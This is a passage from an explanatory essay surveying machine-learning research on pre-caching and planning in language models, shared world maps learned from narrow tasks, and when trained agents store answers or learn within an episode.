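Wu and colleagues then compared the two kinds of training on the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pre-caching became more important as the models got larger and was no longer negligible in the largest one. However, they started from models that had already had ordinary pretraining, so the result does not show how well a large model would do if trained myopically from the start.

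Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, later found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on simple children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 after ordinary training and 3.29 after myopic training. The difference from GPT-2 may partly reflect their method. In Wu and colleagues' method, later losses could still train the weights that extract information from earlier hidden states, while the method Rofin and colleagues describe also blocks this. Their networks learned simple grammar about equally well with both kinds of training, but pre-caching mattered more for tracking how far into the story a passage came.

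### Knowledge that the next word does not need

Rofin and colleagues identify another way a network can learn things that do not help with its next prediction. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if training builds a computation because it helps at one position, the network may also carry it out at positions where it is useless. They call this *circuit sharing*.

Rofin and colleagues measured each influence in a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing tiles on 64 squares. At any moment, the contents of some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. Simple readouts of the network's hidden states recovered these squares less accurately than the relevant ones, but still better than chance. The researchers then retrained the network to measure what caused it to represent the irrelevant squares. The effect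 of the immediate prediction was indistinguishable from zero, while pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed.

A network cannot learn some computations without pre-caching, because they take two rounds of attention. Suppose it must find which word most often follows "A" in a random list. Each position must first record whether the previous word was "A", and a later position can then collect the marked words. The record doesn't help a position predict the next word, which is random, so myopic networks never learned the task, even with circuit sharing.

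But a network can contain information about future words without having computed it to predict them. Rofin and colleagues used Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, to fit simple predictors of words up to five places further ahead. These predictors relied more on features that helped predict the next word than on features that mainly affected later predictions. This supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis for information about those later words, although they could examine only the finished model, not its training.

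Engineers can also try to separate the two jobs. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) treats present and future losses as competing demands on the hidden state. A design that separated the gradients of the two losses gave the model a persistent internal state that mattered more to its later predictions than the state from an alternative design.

### Planning a word in advance

Sometimes a model has to look ahead to get the next word right. In "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" because the word after it is likely to be "accountant". The loss on "an" alone can teach a model to anticipate "accountant". Writers usually know what they are about to say, so predicting their next word can require working out what comes after it.

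Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for planning. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce both that word (*forward planning*) and words that lead up to it (*backward planning*).

The two smallest models always answered "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and Hanna and Ameisen found that features for words such as "accountant" were active in the model before it produced the article. Switching these features off made the model worse at producing "an", and strengthening them in models that had failed made those models much better at it. Smaller models therefore had some of the same mechanism but did not use it reliably.

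Rhyming poetry requires a longer plan. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They found features for "rabbit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) recounts that inserting features for a different planned word changed the final word as intended in 70% of 25 poems. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

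Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen-3. The largest model they tested on couplets rhymed about 60% of the time. Changing features at the end of the first line switched it to a different rhyme about 40% of the time, which shows forward planning. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. The model seems to generate most of the line first and retrieve the sound it has to match only near the end. Their automatic search found only some of the rhyme features, so it might have missed some planning.

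A model may not use a planned rhyme even when the rhyme can be read from its hidden state. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break, more easily in larger models. They then replaced that hidden state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Size alone therefore does not explain which models plan at the line break.

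Jacopin tried to reproduce the Claude result in open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When he inserted a feature for a rhyming word at the line break, the word almost always appeared as the first word of the new line, and the rhyme at the end did not change. Replacing the entire internal state at the line break produced the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change. Jacopin regards this as a limit on how widely the original result applies, not as a refutation.

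*What's the plan?* (2026) found more evidence of planning than Hanna and Ameisen did. It tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on rhymes and question answering, and found that adjusting the models' internal states affected both the later target word and the words before it. The difference between the two results suggests that the amount of planning researchers find depends partly on how they intervene.

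Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have used up simpler ways of reducing their loss. Teacher forcing may also weaken the pressure to plan. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies the word, and the model can then predict "accountant" without planning for it. Reinforcement learning on the model's own output removes this help. A model that begins a line badly has to finish it from there, so the reward can affect both the opening words it chooses and the information it prepares for later words.

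## Experiments in which many narrow tasks share one hidden world

The planning experiments used models trained on ordinary text, where nobody can list the facts that the training data imply. Testing whether many narrow tasks give a model knowledge of a single world is easier when researchers build that world themselves. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) does this with a map. "World model" here means knowledge of the current state, in this case where cities lie, because the network cannot change the map.

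### Cities known only by number

Park took 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, placed them on a flat map and gave each a random number. Park then used the map to produce the answers to seven kinds of question.

| Task | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | A number |
| Compass | In which direction does one city lie from another? | One of eight directions |
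| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | 0 to 180 degrees |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | A number |
| Perimeter | How long is the boundary of a shape with cities at its corners? | A number |
| Inside | Does a city lie within the area that several others enclose? | True or false |
| Crossing | Does the line between two cities cross the line between two others? | True or false |

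A training example might state that the distance between city 865 and city 4879 is 769. A small six-layer transformer learns to predict each next character in such examples. It never receives coordinates, and the cities' randomly assigned numbers give no clue to their locations.

One distance only places city 865 somewhere on a circle around city 4879, whose own position is also unknown, but many distances together constrain where the cities can lie. There are about 12.9 million pairs of cities, and the million distance questions in training cover at most 8% of them. A network could memorise those million answers, or it could store two coordinates per city, about 10,000 numbers in all, and calculate any distance from them, including those left out of training.

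### Reading out the map

Park looked for the coordinates with a *linear probe*. As the network reads a city's label, it produces internal values, and Park collected 256 of them for each city. If $h$ is this list, the probe estimates the city's east–west position as

$$\hat{x} = w \cdot h + b$$

which is a weighted sum of the 256 values plus a constant. A second probe estimates the north–south position. Park chose the weights $w$ to fit 3,250 cities and then tested the probes on 1,250 others. The probes had never seen the coordinates of the test cities, so they could succeed only if the network arranged its cities consistently by location.

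For six of the seven tasks, the probes eventually accounted for nearly all the variation in the coordinates, even when a network had trained on that task alone. The exception was crossing, which the network failed to learn when trained on it alone.

A single narrow task was usually enough to produce a map, which fits the theorem about merging states. Two cities in different places have different distances to most other cities, so a network that merged them would get many distance questions wrong. The theorem does not explain why a simple weighted sum can recover the positions, since a network could keep every city distinct with a much more complicated code.

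A probe can show that a network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. The network might compute its answers another way and represent the coordinates only as a by-product. To test whether it uses them, researchers have to change the representation and check whether the answer changes to match, as Hanna and Ameisen did when they switched off the features for "accountant".

A probe also finds only what the researcher trains it to find. When Park viewed the same representations from other directions, cities formed threads in the network trained on distance, a sheet in the one trained on angles, and separate clusters in the one trained on compass directions.

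### Do more tasks produce more similar maps?

To compare whole representations, Park used a score called *centered kernel alignment*, or CKA. For each network, it starts by measuring how similar the internal values are for every pair of cities. This gives a large table with a row and a column for each city. CKA then measures how closely two networks' tables match:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert}$$

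Here $K$ and $L$ are the two tables after subtracting averages. The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator corrects for the overall size of the entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if one network's representation is rotated or uniformly enlarged.

CKA is stricter than a probe. Suppose one network represents four cities as the corners of a square, and another as the corners of a rectangle three times as wide as it is high. A linear probe can recover the true positions perfectly from either network, because it can undo the stretching. But the CKA between the two networks is only 0.78.

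This is why Park's single-task networks could all contain the map and still differ, with some pairs scoring as low as 0.48. After training on two tasks each, every pair in Park's main comparison scored above 0.84, including pairs with no task in common. For pairs with no task in common, the average score in the later layers levelled off at about 0.85 with two and three tasks per network, but an earlier layer continued to converge.

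The multitask scaling hypothesis predicts this pattern. Park's evidence for it avoids some problems with the earlier comparisons of language and vision models. Park compared the same layer in each network rather than searching for the best match. The score also doesn't seem to be high by default, because the network that failed to learn crossing scored close to zero against the others.

All the networks had the same design, and each read 42 million examples in total. But each task had its own million distinct examples, so a network trained on two tasks saw twice as many distinct examples as a network trained on one, and saw each of them half as often. Park concludes that the variety of tasks caused the convergence. This seems likely, but the experiment does not completely separate the effect of variety from that of the amount of distinct data.

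Each of the six successful tasks had already led a network to represent the cities distinctly, so adding a second task mainly changed how the network arranged them, which the theorem about merging states does not determine. In the network trained on all seven tasks, the arrangement looked like a world map even without a probe. Park plotted the cities along the directions in which their representations varied most, a method that does not use the true coordinates. It is still unknown why training on several tasks makes the map visible in this way.

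### Tasks that networks learn only in company

The network could not learn crossing alone, but it did when Park added any one of the other six tasks. Park suspects that the companion task teaches the network where the cities are, and that the network can then use those positions for crossing. Crossing alone provides a weak training signal. The answer depends on four unknown positions at once and is either true or false, so a slightly better position for one city may barely change the loss.

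Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied a sharper version of this effect. Their networks received a row of 64 bits and had to decide whether a particular set of 16 contained an odd number of ones. Even a method that uses 15 of the 16 bits does no better than guessing. The 16 bits were split into four groups of four, and each of four simpler tasks was to make the same decision for one group.

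When the training mix included the simpler tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the 16-bit task, typically within 200 million examples, of which a fifth were 16-bit questions. When Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the 16-bit task alone, none had learned it after two billion examples, roughly 50 times as many 16-bit questions as the successful networks typically needed.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the broadly trained networks first learned to answer for each group of four and then combined the four answers. Networks with a single hidden layer, which have less room to combine earlier results this way, learned the 16-bit task more slowly and less often (19 of 40).

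In both experiments, the companion tasks made it possible for gradient descent to find the best solution to the hard task, which was the same with or without them. This role for training on many tasks is separate from the one in the theorems, which concern what the best solution must contain. It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad range of text.

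### Adding cities to a finished map

If a network uses one map for all its tasks, learning where a new city lies should help it answer every kind of question about that city. Park tested this by inventing 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean and calling them Atlantis. Park then took the network that had learned all seven tasks and fine-tuned it on 100,000 examples of one task involving the new cities, mixed with older examples so that the network would not forget them.

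The results depended heavily on which task taught the network about Atlantis. When it learned through angles, it also improved considerably on the other kinds of question about Atlantis. When it learned through distances, it could answer questions about distances but did not improve on anything else.

The distance questions contained enough information to locate the new cities. Distances to three known cities determine a position, as long as the three don't lie in a straight line, and each new city appeared in about a thousand examples or more. Training on distances had even helped form the network's original map. But gradient descent produced a network that could answer the new questions without putting the new cities on that map.

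Sharing the same weights means that training on one task can improve performance on another, but does not guarantee it. Correcting the exam model's mistake about antibiotics improves its answers about head injuries only if the correction changes something that both kinds of question use.

Park then fine-tuned the network on every pair of tasks. If two tasks simply combined their benefits, each pair should do as well on a given kind of question as the better of its two members. Several pairs did worse than that, and all of them included the distance task. The perimeter task did not cause the same problem, even though a perimeter is a sum of distances.

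When Park used a probe trained on the ordinary cities to locate Atlantis, its errors were nearly ten times larger if the fine-tuning had included the distance task. Park hypothesizes that gradient descent stored the new cities in "hidden spaces", parts of the representation that the distance task could use but the other tasks did not. The probe's failure therefore shows that the network's information about where the new cities were was in a different form than for the other cities, not that the network lacked this information.

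When Park included Atlantis in the original training, the probes located its cities as accurately as any others, so the mid-ocean location was not inherently difficult. A network with about four times as many parameters had the same trouble with distance, so lack of capacity does not seem to be the cause either.

Park calls distance a *divergent* task because networks trained on it alone had representations unlike those of the other networks. Pairs of tasks that produced more similar representations when trained separately also tended to show better transfer in fine-tuning, though the relationship was loose. Distance was the only task Park classed as divergent, and Park describes the findings as correlational. They come from small networks of one type, so we cannot assume distances would cause the same difficulty in a large language model.

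### Identifying an unnamed city

Distances worked much better in an earlier experiment with large language models. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could reconstruct a fact removed from its training data if indirect evidence remained. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". One of these places was Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away from it, and no training example named or described the hidden city.

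When Treutlein and colleagues asked for the name of the hidden city, the models gave the right one 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had learned to choose between typical foods from the city's country and from its neighbours, assigning a probability of 57% to the right food.

The models learned this during training rather than working it out when asked. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt and did not let the model write out its reasoning, it essentially failed to identify the city.

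Another of their tasks shows even more clearly that training can extract a fact no single episode contains. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on individual flips of biased coins. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models were not good at stating the bias, but those trained on the 80% coin tended to give that figure a higher probability, and the researchers used this to identify the coin correctly for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models. Overall, they found this kind of learning unreliable, especially when the hidden structure was complex.

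Why did distances help GPT-3.5 identify Paris, but fail to put Atlantis on Park's map? One likely reason is that GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris. It only had to learn which known city the label stood for, whereas Park's network had to add a place it had never encountered. (The language models also saw directions, and they were vastly larger.)

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports some support for this explanation in the open 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3. In several tasks of this kind, fine-tuning had nearly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, a *steering vector*, to the model's internal values. Wang and colleagues suggest that this vector pushes the model towards a concept it already has, which other parts of the model can then use.

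However, they call this a "fuzzy hypothesis", and some of their results complicate it. For hidden mathematical functions, repeated training runs produced considerably different vectors. These vectors also differed from the obvious candidate, the difference between the model's representations of the real function and of its label. On the hidden-city task, fine-tuning every layer almost completely failed to teach the model which city it was, while fine-tuning a single layer had some success. The researchers think training one layer generally works at least as well because it is less prone to overfitting.

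### One map or many local rules?

A network can also get the right answers by learning many narrow rules. The best-known dispute about this concerns Othello. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that a transformer trained only to predict legal moves had learned to represent the contents of the board. Many people took this as evidence that predicting sequences can produce a world model.

Later analysis suggested that the network kept track of the board with a "bag of heuristics". *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of one of these heuristics. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent. A human player would learn one rule for capturing tiles and apply it everywhere on the board.

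The two findings are compatible because a probe can recover the board whether the network calculated it with one general rule or with thousands of local ones. The Othello network therefore still has a world model in the sense that it represents the current state. But in positions that the local rules do not cover, it may represent the board incorrectly, even though a general rule would still work.

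Kumar and colleagues argue that ordinary training tends to produce what they call a *fractured entangled representation*. A representation is fractured if the network learns the same thing several times separately, such as one way to add pencils and another to add chickens. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, for example if changing a person's hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees behind them.

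Kumar and colleagues base their argument mainly on two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Visitors to the website Picbreeder evolved the first network by repeatedly choosing images they found interesting, without setting out to make a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained the second by gradient descent to copy that image.

The two networks produce identical-looking pictures in different ways. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing a single weight can make the skull open its mouth or wink. The trained network seems to treat the two sides separately until its last layer, and changing one of its weights usually distorts the image in a meaningless way.

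This shows that perfect performance does not guarantee a well-organised representation. It is weaker evidence about broad training, because the second network had only one image to copy. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this. They ask what would happen if a network had to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions, and accept that it might eventually learn that skulls are symmetrical. They also note that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 could do both. They cannot tell whether GPT-4 learned a single method of addition or enough separate ones to handle both cases.

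They also worry about the order in which models learn. Children study arithmetic before calculus, but a language model trains on both at once. It may need some arithmetic for calculus before its general arithmetic works well enough, and so develop a separate version. The experiment with 64 bits gives some reason for optimism, because its networks also trained on simple and difficult tasks together, yet they learned the simple ones first and apparently built on them.

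Those networks were not neatly organised either. In a related experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated composite tasks, then removed as many neurons as they could without losing the first task. A little further training often restored some ability at the second, which suggests that the networks used some of the same neurons for both tasks. The overlap varied greatly between training runs.

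Park's results also support both sides. Training on several tasks gave the networks more regular and more similar maps, as an optimist would expect. But the difficulty with Atlantis suggests that a map can look unified when the network answers questions, yet not behave that way when the network learns something new. Park mentions fractured representations as one possible explanation.

Fracturing may be avoidable with gradient descent. In *Are UFOs Real?*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the skull paper, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the internal values of the first. They then rewarded the first network both for doing its task and for having values that were easy to compress. Networks that learned to draw Picbreeder images this way had visibly more regular representations.

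The method also helped a small transformer learn division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Such networks often memorise the training problems long before they can solve new ones. With the extra reward, the typical network learned to solve new problems in about a twelfth as many training steps as one trained with weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small. Both networks trained on the same kind of problems, so the training method, as well as the tasks, affects how well a network organises its knowledge.

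## When training stores the answer and when it leaves the agent to learn

Park's cities never moved, so a network could learn their positions once and use them in every episode. Other facts change between episodes, such as which of two identical-looking slot machines is the good one. For such facts, training can give the agent either a fixed response that does well on average or a procedure for finding out the answer during the episode. In the earlier machine example, a fixed response was best when the agent had up to three turns, and finding out was best when it had four.

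When training leaves the agent to learn during the episode, researchers call this *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. If the network's weights are frozen then, it has to rely on in-context learning.

### How long an agent must live for learning to pay

*Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2022) works out when each outcome is better. In each episode, the agent makes $T$ choices between two options. One always gives a reward of zero. The other gives an average reward $\mu$, which is fixed within an episode but drawn for each episode from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$. Individual rewards vary around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma_l$. So $\sigma_p$ measures how much environments differ, $\sigma_l$ measures how hard it is to learn about one, and $T$ is the agent's lifetime.

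The agent tries the uncertain option $n$ times and then commits to whichever option looks better. Its estimate of $\mu$ is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{-1/\sigma_p^2 + n\bar r/\sigma_l^2}{1/\sigma_p^2 + n/\sigma_l^2}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average payment so far. The noisier the payments, the closer the estimate stays to −1. Over the whole episode, the agent expects to earn

$$-n + (T-n)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mu\,P(\hat\mu>0\mid\mu)\right]$$

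The first term is the average loss from the trials. The second is what the agent earns afterwards by choosing the uncertain option whenever its estimate is above zero. If the best value of $n$ is zero, the agent should never try the uncertain option, and a fixed response is optimal.

The formula gives these results for four combinations of the variables:

| How much environments differ ($\sigma_p$) | Noise in each payment ($\sigma_l$) | Lifetime ($T$) | Best number of trials | Expected total |
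|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 2 | 33 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,000 | about 60 | about 209 |

In the first row, the uncertain option is better in only about 2% of episodes, so the agent has little to learn. Instincts are usually explained the same way, as behaviour that evolution hard-codes because it works for nearly every member of a species.

In the third row, the uncertain option is better in 31% of episodes, and an agent that knew which option was better would expect to earn about 40. But the payments are so noisy that an agent that had to find out would lose more by testing the uncertain option than it could recover in the time left. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that a fixed response can be optimal even when adapting would be highly beneficial, if the agent could not adapt soon enough to profit.

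The boundary between the two outcomes is sharp. With the noisy payments in the third row, the best number of trials is zero for a lifetime of 108 choices and eight for 109. The agent should make either several trials or none, because one or two would reveal too little to be worth making.

The formula somewhat understates the value of exploring because it fixes the number of trials in advance. An agent that could stop after a few bad results would lose less by exploring, so learning would be worthwhile in some shorter lifetimes.

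### Do trained networks find the same boundary?

Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on many combinations of the three variables. At each step, the network received its last action, its last reward and the time elapsed. They then tested the networks in episodes where the uncertain option was always worse, and counted how often the networks tried it.

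The results closely matched the theory. Some networks explored and then settled on one option, while others always chose the safe option, even when it was worse. As predicted, longer lifetimes made learning worthwhile in noisier environments.

Training did not always find the better strategy near the boundary between problems that favor learning and problems that favor a stored answer. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with different initial weights on a problem where learning was slightly better. Some learned to explore, while the rest never tried the uncertain option. Away from the boundary, all 1,000 networks behaved similarly. Near it, the expected reward has two peaks, one for each strategy, and gradient descent can reach either.

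The same pattern appeared in a small maze with three rewards. The small reward was always in the same place, the medium one was in one of five places, and the large one was in one of eleven. After reaching a reward, the agent returned to the start and could collect more. Agents trained with short lifetimes walked repeatedly to the small reward. Agents trained with longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those trained with still longer lifetimes searched for the large one. The agents that searched also switched to a nearer reward when they had too little time left to reach a distant one.

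It matters what training scores, as well as how long the agent lives. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) selected networks by how well they performed after a period of gradient descent, but passed on the weights the networks had before it. After 4,000 generations, the networks were no better at a classification task before gradient descent, but they learned it in 148 passes through the data instead of 1,597. The journal assessed the evidence as incomplete.

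### Recognising an old task or working out a new one

A network can also store many tasks and use evidence from the episode to identify the current one. This is a kind of learning within the episode, but it works only for tasks that resemble the stored ones.

Suppose training always uses one of two urns, with 80% or 20% red balls, and the network has to predict the next ball from those already drawn. It is then tested on a new urn, and 55 of the first 100 balls are red. A network that has learned only the two training urns will assign almost all its probability to the first one, because that urn is about a million times more likely than the other to produce this result. It will predict red with a probability of 80%. A network that has learned a general method, and starts by treating every proportion as equally likely, will predict red with a probability of 55%.

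However, the first network does better on the training urns because it needs only enough evidence to tell two urns apart. Training therefore rewards the narrower method, so it is surprising that networks ever learn the general one from a limited set of tasks.

Many short tasks build a broad world model if the set of tasks is large enough. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on problems that were each defined by eight hidden numbers. The network was given up to 16 examples in which those numbers determined the output, apart from some noise, and had to predict the output for new inputs. With up to about 64 different problems in training, it behaved as if it had stored them all and was inferring which one the examples came from, and it did poorly on new problems.

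Training on more problems moved the network towards the best general method. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 problems, further training on more examples of each problem made the network rely more on the stored problems, while above it the same training made the network more general. Doubling the number of hidden values only roughly doubled the threshold, although the range of possible problems grows exponentially with that number.

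So training on a finite set of tasks can produce a method that works well beyond them, even though a network that had stored every training problem would have a lower training loss. This is another case where gradient descent does not reach the optimum the theorems describe.

### When in-context learning fades

A network may learn a general method and later lose it. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave networks several labelled handwritten characters, followed by one without a label. The network could copy the missing label from the prompt, which always included labelled examples of that character, or memorise it, because each character kept the same label throughout training.

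To test whether the network was recalling memorised labels or reading them from the prompt, the researchers gave familiar characters new labels in the prompt. The network at first learned to use these labels, then gradually lost the ability as training continued, even though its training loss kept falling. Training on more characters slowed the decline. *L2 regularisation*, a penalty on large weights, seemed to prevent the decline, but the network then memorised few labels. The researchers did not test large language models.

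Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both findings as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They compare a memorising strategy, which knows only the training tasks, with a generalising one, which knows the wider distribution they came from. After $N$ training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \log 2\,\left(K_M^\beta - K_G^\beta\right)$$

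Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising strategy's loss is on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ measure the complexity of the two strategies, estimated by compressing the code and data each needs. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to the networks' behaviour.

Early in training, $N$ is small, so the second term dominates and favours the simpler, general strategy. As $N$ grows, the memorising strategy's lower loss counts for more and eventually outweighs its complexity. Adding tasks makes memorising more complex, which delays the switch to it. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the training needed. The delay is even longer if the extra tasks also shrink memorising's advantage in loss.

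With only these three constants to fit, the formula predicted the networks' outputs very well across three kinds of problem. For regression, the average $R^2$ was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula represents as a smaller penalty for complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that compressed size is a crude measure of how hard a strategy is for a transformer to implement.

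*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) examines the circuits inside small transformers, and its results suggest that the speed of learning matters too. The networks were trained on sequences of ten symbols, where each symbol's probability depended on the one before it and each task had its own set of probabilities. Networks trained on more than about 94 tasks learned the best general method first, while those trained on fewer memorised the tasks without first learning that method.

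Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. In their account, whichever circuit starts predicting well first takes over and leaves the other with little training signal. Close to 94 tasks, the outcome depended on the initial weights, much as it did for Lange and Sprekeler's networks. The threshold roughly doubled when the researchers slowed the general circuit, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorising by giving the network the task's identity.

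It is less clear whether a general method can last indefinitely. Raventós and colleagues found that, with enough tasks, longer training only made networks more general. Wurgaft and colleagues instead found a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, although their formula allows the time this takes to grow without limit. Gibson and colleagues estimate that their networks would lack the capacity to memorise more than about 7,000 tasks. They extrapolated this figure from how quickly memorising slowed as they added tasks.

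The two strategies can also overlap. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that had stopped learning from the prompt but still depended on it. They needed the memorised label to appear in the prompt, next to any character, and did little better than chance if it was missing. Both strategies used the same circuits in the network's second layer, and the slow growth of the later strategy helped the earlier one, in-context learning, to appear. In-context learning persisted when the prompt contained the exact image that the network had to label.

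### Stable and changing worlds

In all these experiments, the training tasks stayed the same. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) varied how quickly the tasks changed during training and how reliable the examples in the prompt were. Networks stored the answer when the tasks were stable, and relied on the prompt when the tasks changed quickly and the examples were reliable.

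Ku and colleagues compare this to evolution. Water fleas grow a protective helmet only if they detect chemicals from predators. This is useful because the danger varies and the chemicals indicate it well. If predators were always present, a flea could grow the helmet without waiting for a cue.

The networks learned the easier strategy first. They started by using the prompt when there were 1,623 characters to memorise, but with only 100, they memorised first and turned to the prompt later. When the examples were perfectly reliable, they kept using the prompt even in a completely stable world. Longer training might have changed this, since the networks trained for 50,000 steps, while most of the 2023 experiments on fading ran for 50 million.

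### What short episodes favour

Training can store knowledge even when episodes are short. The agents with the shortest lives in the maze still knew where the small reward was, because it was in the same place in all of their million training episodes. But their lives were too short for them to benefit from looking for the other two rewards, so they learned a fixed route instead of a way to search.

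This disadvantage applies mainly when the agent has to give up reward to learn. In the 2023 experiment by Singh and colleagues, each episode required only one answer, yet the networks learned to learn from the prompt, at least for a time. The prompt already contained the labelled examples, and Good's theorem implies that information available without losing reward can be worth using even for a single decision. Lange and Sprekeler's agent, by contrast, lost an average of 1 unit of reward each time it tried the uncertain option.

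Short episodes may also favour recognising stored tasks over working out new ones. Gibson and colleagues point out that recognising a task needs a shorter sequence than working out a new one, if the network has stored the task. An agent that sees little evidence in each episode could therefore do well by storing many situations and quickly telling them apart. The exam model would be doing this if it read three symptoms and recalled a stored disease.

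Longer episodes can make learning to learn harder in some respects. Gibson and colleagues' theory predicts that the general circuit takes about four times as many updates to form with sequences of 1,000 symbols as with sequences of 100. They confirmed this kind of scaling with a basic form of gradient descent, but more sophisticated training methods followed it less closely.

A strategy suited to short episodes can become a handicap when the agent has more time. Lange and Sprekeler give the example of a robot that has to adapt quickly to avoid damage. Training it with a short lifetime encourages quick adaptation, but also pushes it towards not learning at all. In the maze, agents did worse the more their test lifetime differed from their training lifetime. Agents trained with 10-step lifetimes and then given 100 steps kept going back to the small reward, although they had time to find a larger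 one.

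## Exploration as a trained habit, and how far current agents have it

Training left Lange and Sprekeler's short-lived agents with a habit of not exploring. Training might also produce the opposite habit, of exploring even though the agent's own goal gives it no reason to. An agent with short goals could then find things out for itself, beyond what training had stored in its weights.

### Greedy agents that explore

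Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained agents without a bonus for exploring. Each agent was a language model with 3 billion parameters that read a record of recent actions and rewards and estimated the reward from each possible action. Software then chose the action with the highest estimate.

In one problem, the agent chose among three slot machines with unknown chances of paying, and each episode was a single play. In the other, it had to cross a small grid to a goal without falling into a hole, and it earned more for arriving sooner. After each episode, a new set of machines or a new grid replaced the old one with probability $1/n$, so each lasted $n$ episodes on average.

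In the table, a score of 0 means random play and 1 means perfect play. Thompson sampling is a standard exploration method.

| Average episodes before a change | Thompson sampling, machines | Trained agent, machines | Trained agent, grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.614 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.339 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.092 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | −0.066 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

When nothing repeated, the agent scored about the same on the machines as random play. It also needed memory, as its score on the machines fell from 0.704 to −0.052 when it had room for only 32 tokens of history.

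These agents had a reason to explore, because their estimates included reward from later episodes. Rentschler and Roberts then gave later episodes no weight, so the agent chose the actions it expected to bring the most reward in the current episode. They had predicted exploration would disappear. The score fell from 0.670 to 0.408 on the grid but hardly changed on the machines.

They explain this by what they call *pseudo-Thompson sampling*. In ordinary Thompson sampling, the agent draws one plausible value for each option from its beliefs, takes the option with the highest draw, and updates its beliefs on the result. Suppose the agent can choose between a sure payment of 0.6 and the earlier machine, which is equally likely to be good (and pay with probability 0.8) or bad (0.2). A Thompson sampler plays the machine half the time, because there is a 50% chance that the machine is the better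 option. After one loss, the sampler plays it 20% of the time, and after two losses about 6%. The probability never reaches zero, so the sampler never permanently abandons a good machine.

A Thompson sampler explores because its choices reflect its uncertainty, whether or not it will be able to use what it learns. Even with only one turn, it plays the machine half the time and earns 0.05 less on average than it would by taking the sure payment.

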